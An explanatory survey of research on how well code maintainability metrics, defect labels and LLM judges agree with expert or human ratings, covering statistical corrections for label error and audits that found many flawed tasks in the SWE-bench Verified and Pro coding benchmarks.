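Few studies compare expert ratings with later effort on the same code, because both cost money. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, hired four consultancies to separately build a web system from the same specification. Two experienced engineers ranked the four systems by maintainability. When Simula later replaced the underlying platform, it hired six developers to adapt the systems and add a reporting feature.

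Yamashita and Counsell (2012), in *Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability*, compared the rankings with the hours and defects from each developer's first assignment:

| System | Lines | Experts' ranks (1 is best) | Code smells | Smells per 1,000 lines | Average hours | Defect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,205 | 1 and 1 | 111 | 13.5 | 84 | 15 |
| B | 26,662 | 4 and 3 | 161 | 6.0 | 131 | 21 |
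| C | 5,768 | 3 and 4 | 44 | 7.6 | 59 | 9.5 |
| D | 9,942 | 2 and 2 | 97 | 9.8 | 63 | 10 |

Both experts ranked A first, but it took more work than C or D. One expert ranked C third and the other ranked it last, yet it took the least work. They had warned that C might be easy to change in small ways but could not realistically be extended much, and the tasks turned out to be small or medium-sized. A single rank can't capture a judgement that depends on the size of the change, and neither can the panel's overall grade for a file.

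Ranking the four systems by number of smells gives the correct order of maintenance effort, and ranking them by number of lines only swaps A and D. Ranking by smells per line does badly because it makes B, which took the most effort to maintain, look the best. SonarQube's rating had a similar problem on the panel's files because it divides by length, which favoured long files.

This is very little data, since only one developer started with B and only one with D. The two who started with A took 57 and 110 hours, so if only the faster one had worked on it, A would have taken less time than D. A measure with no connection to effort would also put four systems in the right order by chance one time in 24. Yamashita and Counsell report a "kappa" of 0.50 for the experts and 0.75 for the number of smells, but these figures are the share of systems that each method put in the correct category out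 of three. Corrected for chance, they fall to 0.20 and 0.64.

*Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012) applied more metrics, including the Maintainability Index, to the same systems. The metrics gave inconsistent results. Only size and low cohesion (classes whose parts have little to do with each other) were strongly associated with extra maintenance effort.

### How length can make a metric look predictive

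Suppose a tool flags 100 of 200 files, most of them long. Half of all long files have a fault, compared with a tenth of short ones.

| | Flagged files with a fault | Other files with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Long files | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Short files | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All files | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Overall, flagged files are more than twice as likely as unflagged files to have a fault, but among files of similar length, the two groups are equally likely to have one. A study that reported only the bottom row would validate the tool, even though the tool would fail the non-collinearity criterion.

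El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, showed that this happens with real metrics. (A journal published a later version in 2001.) They studied 174 classes from a C++ telecommunications system and recorded which had a fault that caused a failure in use. Four metrics seemed to predict faults. The last two columns give the factor by which the odds of a fault change when the metric rises by one standard deviation.

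| Metric | Correlation with length | Metric alone | With length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods in the class, weighted by complexity | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Methods the class has or calls directly | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added to the inherited ones | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Other classes it is linked to | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |

None of the figures in the last column differs significantly from 1, the value that means no effect. Most earlier validation studies did not control for class length, so their positive results may have shown only that long classes have more faults.

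The metrics may still carry information beyond class length. With correlations as high as 0.88 and only 174 classes, it is hard to separate a metric's effect from that of length. El Emam and colleagues also reanalysed another team's data on 32 classes and found that several design metrics still predicted defects after controlling for length. They asked researchers to re-examine the old results but did not claim that every metric would fail.

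Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, found much the same with time as the outcome. They used the Simula systems again but looked at individual files. The developers modified 298 Java files, and a plug-in in their editor recorded how long each person spent on each file. Differences between developers, systems and rounds of work explained 15% of the variation in time. Adding file length raised this to 38%, slightly more than the 36% reached by adding counts of 12 kinds of smell instead. Adding both raised it to 42%.

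The final model also controlled for the number of times a developer saved a changed version of the file, and in that model no smell was associated with extra effort. If a smell makes developers try several times before a change works, this adjustment hides some of the harm. When only length was controlled for, one of the 12 smells was associated with extra effort at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce at least one such result nearly half the time if the 12 tests were independent. However, some smells were rare. The four systems had only 11 "God Classes", classes that do too much of a system's work, so the study could have missed a large effect.

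Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, argued that size is not a confounder, because a confounder must causally precede the metric and size does not. This is a reasonable objection if the question is what causes faults. If poor design makes a class long and the length then leads to faults, controlling for length removes part of the effect of poor design. But someone choosing a reference label needs to know whether the tool's output provides information that a line count doesn't, and that requires a comparison with length whatever the causal order.

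### Code Health, defects and task times

Tornhill and Borg (2022) report some of the most favourable results for any maintainability score in *Code Red*. They analysed 30,737 files from 39 commercial codebases and matched each file's Code Health with records from Jira, which teams use to track tasks and defects. They counted a file as healthy if it scored at least 8, whereas the later benchmark set the threshold at 9.

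| Category | Files | Average defects per file | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 27,352 | 0.25 | 5.4 days |
| Warning | 3,035 | 0.94 | 9.7 days |
| Alert | 350 | 3.70 | 12.2 days |

Alert files had 15 times as many defects as healthy ones, and tasks that touched them took 124% longer. The longest task per alert file took, on average, about nine times as long as the longest task per healthy file, which makes work on alert files hard to schedule.

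The defect counts are per file and aren't adjusted for length. If alert files were 15 times as long as healthy ones, they would have 15 times as many defects at the same rate per line. The paper doesn't give file lengths, so readers can't tell how much of the difference length explains. The counts also aren't adjusted for how often people changed each file, and every change can introduce a defect.

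Tornhill and Borg compared Code Health with lines of code as a predictor of task time. The correlations were −0.58 for Code Health and 0.13 for "added" lines. If the second figure refers to file length, length does not explain the link between Code Health and task time. But the first figure looks too high for individual files. It implies that the score explains about 34% of the variation in task time, whereas the test statistics for the three categories imply about 5%. It seems unlikely that the whole gap arises because the categories are coarser than the score. The correlation may have been calculated from averages over many files. The anonymised data are public, so an outsider could check.

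The times are also imprecise. They start when a developer marks a task as in progress, so they probably include nights, weekends and other work. If a change involves several files, the full time is counted for each file.

As CodeScene's founder, Tornhill has a conflict of interest here too. All the codebases belong to the company's customers, and the selection criteria are confidential. Tornhill and Borg acknowledge that frequent defects might lead to worse code, rather than the reverse. Their conclusion that companies would get "15 times fewer bugs" by improving their code goes well beyond what such a comparison can show.

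*On the diffuseness and the impact on maintainability of code smells* (2017) offers some further support. It covers 395 releases of 30 open-source projects, with 17,350 smells that the researchers checked by hand. Classes with smells changed more often and had more faults than classes without them. However, many of the most common smells involved long or complex code, so class size may explain part of the difference. Two earlier studies of God Classes show how much size can matter. According to Sjøberg and colleagues, one found that these classes changed more often than others, while a later one, by some of the same researchers and on some of the same programs, found that they changed less often and had fewer defects. Yamashita and Counsell report that the later study had adjusted for size.

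*Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, mostly from 2010 to 2025, concludes that smells in class design are fairly consistently associated with faults. Their independent effect on directly measured effort is inconsistent when studies consider confounders. A smell-based score therefore seems reasonable for deciding which files to inspect for faults, but there is much less support for using it to predict how long maintenance will take.

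### SonarQube's violations and repair times

SonarQube predicts repair times in minutes, so these predictions should be easier to test than a grade. Borg and colleagues summarise several studies by Lenarduzzi's group that tested them. The number of violations in a file did not correlate with the time developers took to resolve issues, and the repair-time estimates were inaccurate and generally too high. The summary comes from a competitor of SonarQube, but the research does not.

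According to Tornhill and Borg, the study behind the first result measured lead time, which runs from the request to the finished change and includes time in the queue. That wait depends largely on the request's priority, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of the code.

If SonarQube doubled every repair time, a manager's budget would be wrong, but the ranking of files by repair time would not change. A comparison of developers like Graf-Vlachy and Wagner's would also still hold, because every developer's debt would double. It would be a problem if SonarQube overestimated repair times for some rules much more than for others, because developers who tended to break those rules would seem to create more debt.

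Even perfect estimates of the time needed to fix a flaw would not measure maintainability, because they leave out the extra work the flaw causes until it is fixed. Tornhill and Borg make this point using the debt metaphor, in which that extra work is the interest. A badly named field may take two minutes to rename and never delay anyone, while a confusing name in code that people read every week may waste hours.

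### Metrics and measured understanding

Developers have to understand code before they can change it. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) tested that understanding directly. The researchers showed 63 people, mostly students but including 13 professionals, up to eight Java methods each. Participants said whether they had understood each method, and those who said yes answered three questions about it with the code hidden. The researchers compared the results of 444 attempts with 121 metrics of the code, its documentation and the participant's experience.

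No metric had a correlation stronger than about 0.16 with any measure of understanding. Of the 73 metrics left after removing near-duplicates, 51 had no correlation above 0.1 with any of these measures. Models that combined metrics did better, with a correlation of up to 0.37 with the share of correct answers, but their predictions of that share were still off by an average of 0.29.

Scalabrino and colleagues chose only methods of 30 to 70 lines, to avoid trivial and very difficult ones. This removed most of the variation in length. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a 1,000-line file is harder to understand than a 50-line one, but it suggests that metrics are poor at distinguishing code of similar length.

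It also gives a reason to be cautious about expert ratings. In about a fifth of the attempts, participants said they had understood the method but answered at most one of the three questions correctly. The members of the maintainability panel were more experienced, but nobody tested whether they had understood the files they rated as easy to understand. Scores also varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. Some of the disagreement between raters may therefore reflect real differences in how hard they found the code.

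### Changed lines, fault records and avoided code

Researchers usually have to take outcomes from records made for other purposes, even though outcomes can seem more objective than opinions. Gregor and colleagues at Munich examined the history of three large Java projects, Artemis, RxJava and Spring-Framework, which together have over a million lines. They used labels in each project's issue tracker to find maintenance work, and measured effort by the number of lines developers revised. They compared this effort with metrics of inheritance, duplicated code and links between classes, calculated just before each change.

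No metric correlated with effort in all three projects. Over a project's whole history, the strongest correlation in the main analysis was −0.45, for one measure of links between classes in Spring-Framework. This means that classes with more links needed smaller repairs, the opposite of what one would expect. The correlation for the same measure was only −0.12 in RxJava and −0.08 in Artemis. Even the number of lines in a file was only weakly related to effort.

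Gregor and colleagues also split the histories into quarters and found strong correlations in some of them, both positive and negative. One metric's correlation ranged from −1.00 to +1.00 in Spring-Framework. They conclude that engineers should validate a metric for each project and period. The swings may instead arise because some quarters had very few changes. With two observations and no ties, a rank correlation is always +1 or −1, and with three, this happens by chance a third of the time. The wide swings are therefore poor evidence that the metrics work in some periods, although the weak results for whole histories still stand.

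The number of changed lines may also be the wrong measure of maintenance effort, since a developer can spend a day finding a fault and fix it by changing one line. In Sjøberg and colleagues' data, the number of changed lines correlated at 0.59 with the time spent on a modified file. They cite an earlier study of 98 fault repairs in which the correlation was only 0.36. The choice of measure can decide whether a metric appears to predict effort. According to Gregor and colleagues, the 2012 comparison of the four Simula systems found a perfect correlation between size and hours of work, but a correlation of only 0.4 between size and changed lines.

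Timing people in their editors is better, but it also misses work. During the six first assignments at Simula, the plug-in recorded about 125 of the developers' roughly 478 hours as time in files. The rest presumably went on things like testing, planning and file types the plug-in did not cover.

Fault records are also incomplete. They contain only the faults that somebody noticed, reported and traced to a file, so heavily used code may seem worse because more of its faults are found. El Emam and colleagues could not distinguish a fault that crashed a whole network from one that garbled an unusual address. Labels are often missing too. In Spring-Framework, 58% of the issues lacked the labels Gregor's team needed to recognise maintenance.

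Developers may also avoid changing bad code. The developer who started with System B told the researchers that there had been no refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour) because it was too risky. If developers leave the worst files alone or work around them, those files will have few recorded changes and perhaps few new faults, so a metric that correctly flagged them would appear to fail.

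An experiment can prevent this by randomly assigning people to the code. In *Echoes of AI*, a 2025 experiment on coding assistants, developers added a feature to a Java application with or without an AI assistant. Other developers were then randomly assigned to extend one of the two kinds of code without an assistant. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took. The experiment tested only one round of further work on a fairly small program, but its main outcome was the time people needed to change the code rather than a tool's rating of it.

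## What label errors do to a study's conclusions

Even Code Health, the best of the commercial scores, mislabelled 21 of the expert panel's 304 files. A study that relies on such labels reports the share of files the tool flags, which generally differs from the share that are hard to maintain. Whether the errors undermine the study's conclusions depends on how many there are, which files they affect and how the researchers use the labels.

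### How errors change a rate and a gap

A judge flags some of the items that deserve it and some that do not:

observed rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

The same formula can be rearranged as

observed rate = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × prevalence

Now suppose a researcher compares two systems, and the judge has the same recall and false-positive rate on both. The first term is identical for the two systems, so it disappears when the researcher subtracts one observed rate from the other:

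observed gap = (recall − false-positive rate) × true gap

Statisticians call the multiplier Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that flags good and bad items at the same rate, and negative for one that flags good items at a higher rate than bad ones.

Suppose 20% of System A's files and 30% of System B's are hard to maintain. The table shows what four judges would report if they had the error rates that Borg and colleagues measured against the panel.

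| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | J | System A | System B | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Health | 0.77 | 0.025 | 0.745 | 17.4% | 24.9% | 7.5 points |
| Size baseline | 0.71 | 0.029 | 0.681 | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8 points |
| SonarQube repair time | 0.50 | 0.046 | 0.454 | 13.7% | 18.2% | 4.5 points |
| SonarQube rating | 0.12 | 0.26 | −0.14 | 23.2% | 21.8% | −1.4 points |

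Code Health shrinks the 10-point gap to about 7.5 points but keeps the systems in the right order. SonarQube's rating reverses the order.

A smaller gap is also harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a researcher would need about 290 files from each system with perfect labels, 470 with Code Health and 1,000 with SonarQube's repair time. With SonarQube's rating, adding files would make a wrong conclusion more likely. A study with about 14,000 files from each system would probably find a significant difference in the wrong direction.

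All this assumes that error rates from one set of files hold on another, and they may not. SonarQube's false alarms tended to fall on very short files, so its false-positive rate could be much lower in a project with few of them. If it fell to 5% and recall stayed at 12%, J would be 0.07, and the rating would put the two systems in the right order, with a gap of 0.7 points. The panel's files are human-written Java from five projects, so a study of Python code from a language model would need its own error rates.

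### When a judge errs more on one system

The gap formula also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the systems. Suppose 30% of System C's outputs are faulty and 25% of System D's. The judge has a false-positive rate of 0.05 on both, but it catches 60% of C's faults and 80% of D's, perhaps because C's are subtler.

- System C: 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 21.5% flagged
- System D: 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 23.75% flagged

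The judge therefore ranks C above D, although C is worse. Its J is positive on both systems, and validating it on their pooled outputs would give a recall of about 70%, which looks acceptable.

Label errors may bias comparisons of human and AI-written code. Based on their SWE-CI benchmark, Chen and colleagues suspected that AI-written code is tidy on the surface but complicated underneath. If so, a tool that mostly checks conventions would miss a larger share of the faults in AI-written code than in human code.

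*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much J can vary between systems. Two LLM judges marked two small models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
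| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were far better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's, a larger gap than chance would explain. In mathematics, the differences in marking were small enough to be due to chance. Even so, the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 percentage points, while Mistral Large's raw verdicts showed a 4.6-point difference in the opposite direction. LLM judges tend to favour some systems' answers for reasons unrelated to quality, which is another source of unequal errors.

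### Rare faults

Precision falls as faults become rarer:

precision = recall × prevalence / observed rate

Code Health had a precision of 0.89 on the panel's files, of which 22% were hard to maintain. In a project where only 2% of files are hard to maintain, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.39. A researcher who collected the flagged files to find out what hard-to-maintain code has in common would then be studying mostly maintainable code.

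The observed rate would also be wrong, since Code Health would flag 4.0% of the files, twice the true share. If developers then halved the true share to 1%, the observed rate would fall only to 3.2%, a drop of about a fifth. The same arithmetic applies to a safety judge when unsafe answers are rare, because most of its flags may be false alarms even if its false-positive rate is low.

Label errors make high rates look too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. This judge overestimates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and underestimates it above that. A model that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. For Code Health, the switch from overestimating to underestimating comes at a prevalence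 of about 10%.

### Label noise in software research

Formulas can show what label errors do to a study's results, but not how common those errors are in the labels researchers use. Defect prediction studies often label a file defective if developers changed it to resolve a report filed as a bug in the project's issue tracker. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) checked these labels by reading 7,401 resolved reports from five open-source Java projects, which took 725 hours. One author classified every report using a fixed set of rules. A second author reclassified the 3,093 reports that the first considered misfiled, without seeing the first author's categories, and disagreed on 340.

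Herzig and colleagues concluded that 33.8% of the bug reports were not about bugs. Many asked for improvements, new features or better documentation. They suspect that users call any problem a bug, that many trackers select "bug" by default, and that developers rarely correct the category. After the correction, an average of 39% of the files with at least one bug report had none left, ranging from 21% in Tomcat to 70% in HTTPClient. Between 16% and 40% of the files in the top tenth by number of bugs did not belong there, depending on the project.

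Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a bug. One report concerned database queries that could use a lot of memory. Herzig and colleagues reclassified it as an improvement request because the program contained no defect, but a user whose server had run out of memory might call it a bug. The second reader also saw only reports that the first had rejected, which may have encouraged agreement. Even so, an error rate of a third is high, and such errors also weaken tests of code metrics that use fault records as the outcome.

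Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Mislabelling on the Performance and Interpretation of Defect Prediction*, found that these label errors typically left precision unchanged but lowered recall. They took two of the five projects, Jackrabbit and Lucene, and trained models to predict which files had defects, using either the original labels or the corrected ones. They tested all the models on corrected labels. Models trained on the original labels had only 68% of the recall of models trained on corrected labels in Jackrabbit, and 56% in Lucene.

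The researchers also ranked the metrics by their influence on the predictions. Between 80% and 85% of the metrics in the top rank stayed there when the models learned from the original labels. The second and third ranks were much less stable, and in the worst case only 18% of the metrics kept their place. A study of which metric matters most might therefore reach the right answer from noisy labels, but its ranking of the less influential metrics would be unreliable.

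Two projects are a small sample, but the result is compatible with the earlier one. If four of a file's five bug reports are mistaken, removing them moves the file far down a ranking by number of bugs, but a yes-or-no label still marks it as defective because one report is correct.

The errors were also not random. The best predictor of a mislabelled report was how often the same person had mislabelled reports before. When Tantithamthavorn and colleagues introduced the same number of errors at random, recall fell further, to between 84% and 90% of its level with the real errors. Simulations with random errors can therefore exaggerate the damage. They can also hide it, because errors that affect two systems equally only shrink the measured gap between them, whereas errors concentrated on one system can reverse their ranking.

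*Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (Kang, Aw and Lo, 2022) examined labels assigned by an automatic rule. Developers act on only some of FindBugs' warnings, and earlier researchers had trained models to predict which. Those researchers labelled a warning "actionable" if it had disappeared from the code two years later and a false alarm if it was still there. The models seemed almost perfect, with AUCs of up to 0.99.

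Most of this success came from two mistakes in the experiments. Five of the models' inputs used information from the future labels, and many warnings were in both the training and test data. When Kang and colleagues fixed both mistakes, the average F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.38, which is lower than the 0.43 that calling every warning actionable would have scored.

The labels were also poor. Two of the researchers examined 1,357 warnings that had disappeared. They confirmed that developers had fixed the problem in 49% of cases, judged 13% to be false alarms, and could not classify the other 38%. In one unclear case, the developers had rewritten the surrounding code for another reason, which also removed the warning. The precision of the "actionable" label was therefore between 49% and 87%.

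How long the researchers waited also mattered. In Derby, a database system, the rule labelled 10% of the warnings actionable after two years, 59% after three and 66% after four. In four of the eight projects, the model's AUC crossed 0.5 as the waiting time changed. Kang and colleagues infer that the choice of date can change a study's conclusions. However, several of these changes in AUC were small, such as from 0.52 to 0.48, and may show only that the model had little skill on any date.

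Removing the warnings that had disappeared but that nobody had confirmed raised the model's average AUC from 0.54 to at least 0.66. The bad labels had apparently made the model look worse than it was, although leaving out the unclear cases probably also made the test easier.

### Correcting an observed rate

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the first formula for prevalence. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978, and statisticians have long used it for medical screening tests:

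corrected rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If Code Health flags 24.85% of a system's files, the corrected rate is (0.2485 − 0.025) / (0.77 − 0.025), or 30%.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance that takes this into account:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *F*(1 − *F*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁] / *J*²

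Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* files and *θ* is the corrected rate. *R* is the recall, estimated from *m*₁ items that experts called bad, and *F* is the false-positive rate, estimated from *m*₀ items that they called good. If the 24.85% came from 1,000 files, the 95% interval would run from about 24% to 36%, twice as wide as with perfect labels. Even with unlimited files, the interval would be 30% plus or minus 4.5 points, mainly because the recall was estimated from only 66 hard files.

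Lee and colleagues describe a case in which about 200 human labels give an interval narrower than 10 points. The case is favourable because the judge passes 30% of all answers and also 30% of incorrect ones, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge passed half of the answers, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide, and narrowing it to 10 points would take roughly 900 labels.

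The formula divides by J, so it magnifies any error in the assumed rates when J is close to zero. If 20% of a project's files are hard to maintain and each tool's false-positive rate is two percentage points higher than on the panel's files, the corrected rate would be 22% with Code Health and 9% with SonarQube's rating.

Rare properties are hard to measure for the same reason. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, applies the correction to an LLM judge that decided which of 65,704 pairs of review items were similar. The study estimates the judge's false-positive rate from 94 dissimilar pairs, three of which the judge called similar. If the judge had called 5% of some group of pairs similar, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. With one more error among the 94, the corrected rate would be 0.9%.

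In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an LLM judge checked whether recommended products and films existed in a catalogue. The researchers had only three examples of films outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected film rates came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a company's LLM judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. If the observed rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero or less, whatever the judge's recall.

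The correction also fixes only the overall rate, not the individual labels. The judge in the catalogue study made eight false positives and 16 false negatives. These partly cancelled, so the overall rate was off by only four points, but 24 items still had the wrong label. Correcting the rate therefore doesn't help a study that has to identify which files are hard to maintain.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

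Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the total without estimating recall or the false-positive rate. The judge labels a large sample, and both people and the judge label a small one. The estimate is the judge's average label on the large sample plus the average of the human label minus the judge's label on the small one.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers from a chatbot. People then label another 200, chosen at random:

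| | People: good | People: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 142 | 20 | 162 |
| Judge: bad | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

People passed 74% of the 200 items and the judge passed 81%, so the judge's pass rate was seven points too high. Subtracting seven points from the judge's overall pass rate of 80% gives an estimate of 73%, with a margin of error of 5.0 points. The human labels alone would give 74%, with a margin of 6.1 points.

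A refinement called PPI++ combines the two estimates, weighting them to minimize variance. Here the prediction-powered estimate gets a weight of about 0.7. The combined estimate is 73.3%, with a margin of 4.7 points, which is about as precise as an estimate from 340 human labels.

The two methods fail under different conditions. The judge in this example passes 96% of good answers and 38% of bad ones. If only half of a second chatbot's answers were good, a judge with the same error rates would pass 67% of them. Subtracting the earlier seven-point correction would give 60%, but the Rogan-Gladen formula would give the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because it still works when the share of good answers changes.

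The Rogan-Gladen correction is unreliable, however, when the judge's error rates change from one model to another. Fiedler ran simulations in which two models differed by five points and researchers applied one set of error rates to both. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the correction did worse than no correction. On the biology questions, sharing error rates produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. PPI++ performed much better in the simulations because it used separate human labels for each model.

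Fiedler advises measuring J for every model, reporting the intervals, and sharing error rates only if they appear stable. This is sensible, but it requires human labels for every model, so it loses much of the reduction in labelling that made sharing attractive. If those labels exist, PPI++ is usually the better choice. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

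Most versions of prediction-powered inference require researchers to choose the items for human labelling without regard to earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes influence which models people compare next.

Both corrections bring the judge's total into line with the human labels, so they carry over any mistakes in those labels. In the catalogue study, the labelling form showed labellers the judge's verdict, which probably made the judge look more accurate. For maintainability, the "human label" would have to be a panel's consensus, since individual experts often disagree.

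### How much human labelling a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. If people label a random sample and the estimate has to be unbiased, a judge can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. More machine labels cannot raise this ceiling. Dorner and colleagues then showed that *ρ*² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model gives good answers. In that situation a judge can at best halve the number of human labels.

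Suppose a model gives 900 good answers out of 1,000, and a judge disagrees with people about 100 of them. The value of the judge depends on which 100:

- If it wrongly flags 100 good answers and catches all the bad ones, each human label is worth 1.8.
- If it misses 50 bad answers and wrongly flags 50 good ones, each is worth 1.25.
- If it misses all 100 bad answers, it has flagged nothing and saves no labelling at all.

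Agreement is 90% in every case, so a high agreement rate does not show that a judge is useful.

A judge that is usually right can also rank models incorrectly. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 two-choice questions correctly, while Model E answers those 80 and five others correctly, and Model F answers those 80 and 15 others correctly. If the judge's answers serve as the key, each extra correct answer counts as a mistake, so E scores 95 and F scores 85. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens on two-choice questions when the models correctly answer every question the judge does. On a real four-choice exam, using Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, as the judge badly scrambled the order of the ten leading models of mid-2024 but did not reverse it.

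In tests on two benchmarks, the saving was below a factor of two, and often far below, except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. The judges tested are now old, but the limit is mathematical, so it also holds for better judges whenever the model under test is at least as good at the task as the judge is at marking it.

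The limit does not apply when marking is much easier than answering, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. Safety evaluations may meet neither condition. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human labels a study needs for a chosen precision. It treats expert ratings as the standard wherever the question involves normative judgement, as in safety or mental health.

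Dorner and colleagues' formula applies to any label used as a substitute for an expert rating, including those from static analysers. On the Java panel's files, Code Health's rate of agreement with the experts was higher than the proportion of files that were maintainable, so the factor-of-two ceiling does not hold. With unlimited files from a similar population, 100 expert ratings combined with Code Health would be worth up to about 265 expert ratings alone. The figure would be 218 with the 275-line rule, 139 with SonarQube's repair time and 102 with SonarQube's rating. The figures for the line rule and repair time are probably somewhat too high, because their cut-offs may be partly based on the same files.

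## Test suites as judges of AI-written code

Benchmarks for AI coding usually judge a program by running it. The best known, SWE-bench, appeared in 2023 and draws its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, a bug report or request that developers later resolved by changing the code. A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of edits). The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and passes after the developers' fix. The second passes both before and after it, so it shows whether the patch has broken something else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

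A test suite can mislabel code in two ways. Weak tests accept bad code because they never run the part that fails, and narrow tests reject good code because they require details that a correct solution does not need. If "correct" is the positive class, the first error lowers precision and the second lowers recall.

*Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes tests for a function that visits every item in a list. An AI agent's version differed from the human one in what it returned and how it treated gaps in the list, but the tests checked neither. The instructions did not make the right behaviour clear either, so even a careful reader could not say whether the tests had missed a fault.

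### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove bad problems from SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept the 500 that seemed fair. Scores on the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. The research organisation Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were flawed.

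OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second audit, covering the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
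|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

One of the narrow tests, for the code checker Pylint, imports the function `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working fix that uses a different name fails immediately. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy has wide tests. They cover three issues that the developers resolved in one change, but the model receives the description of only one.

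The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model found hard. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's estimate. The audit also provides little evidence about weak tests. If a problem's tests accept wrong code, a model may "solve" it every time, and OpenAI would have left it out of the sample.

Faults on this scale make a score hard to interpret. The best published result in February was 80.9%, or about 404 problems. On the 418 problems without a known fault, that model could have scored anywhere from 77% to 97%, depending on how many of the faulty ones it passed. Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that leaderboards publish their audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset.

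OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers during training. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem, and all three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

Memory is especially useful when tests are narrow. The tests for one problem from the web framework Django require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this parameter in about version 4.1. A model not trained on Django's release notes might write an equally good fix and fail. The tests therefore accept a larger share of correct fixes from some models than from others, which can rank two models in the wrong order.

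### The replacement, and where the benchmark stands

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and the same kind of grading. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Five engineers reviewed each of these and judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

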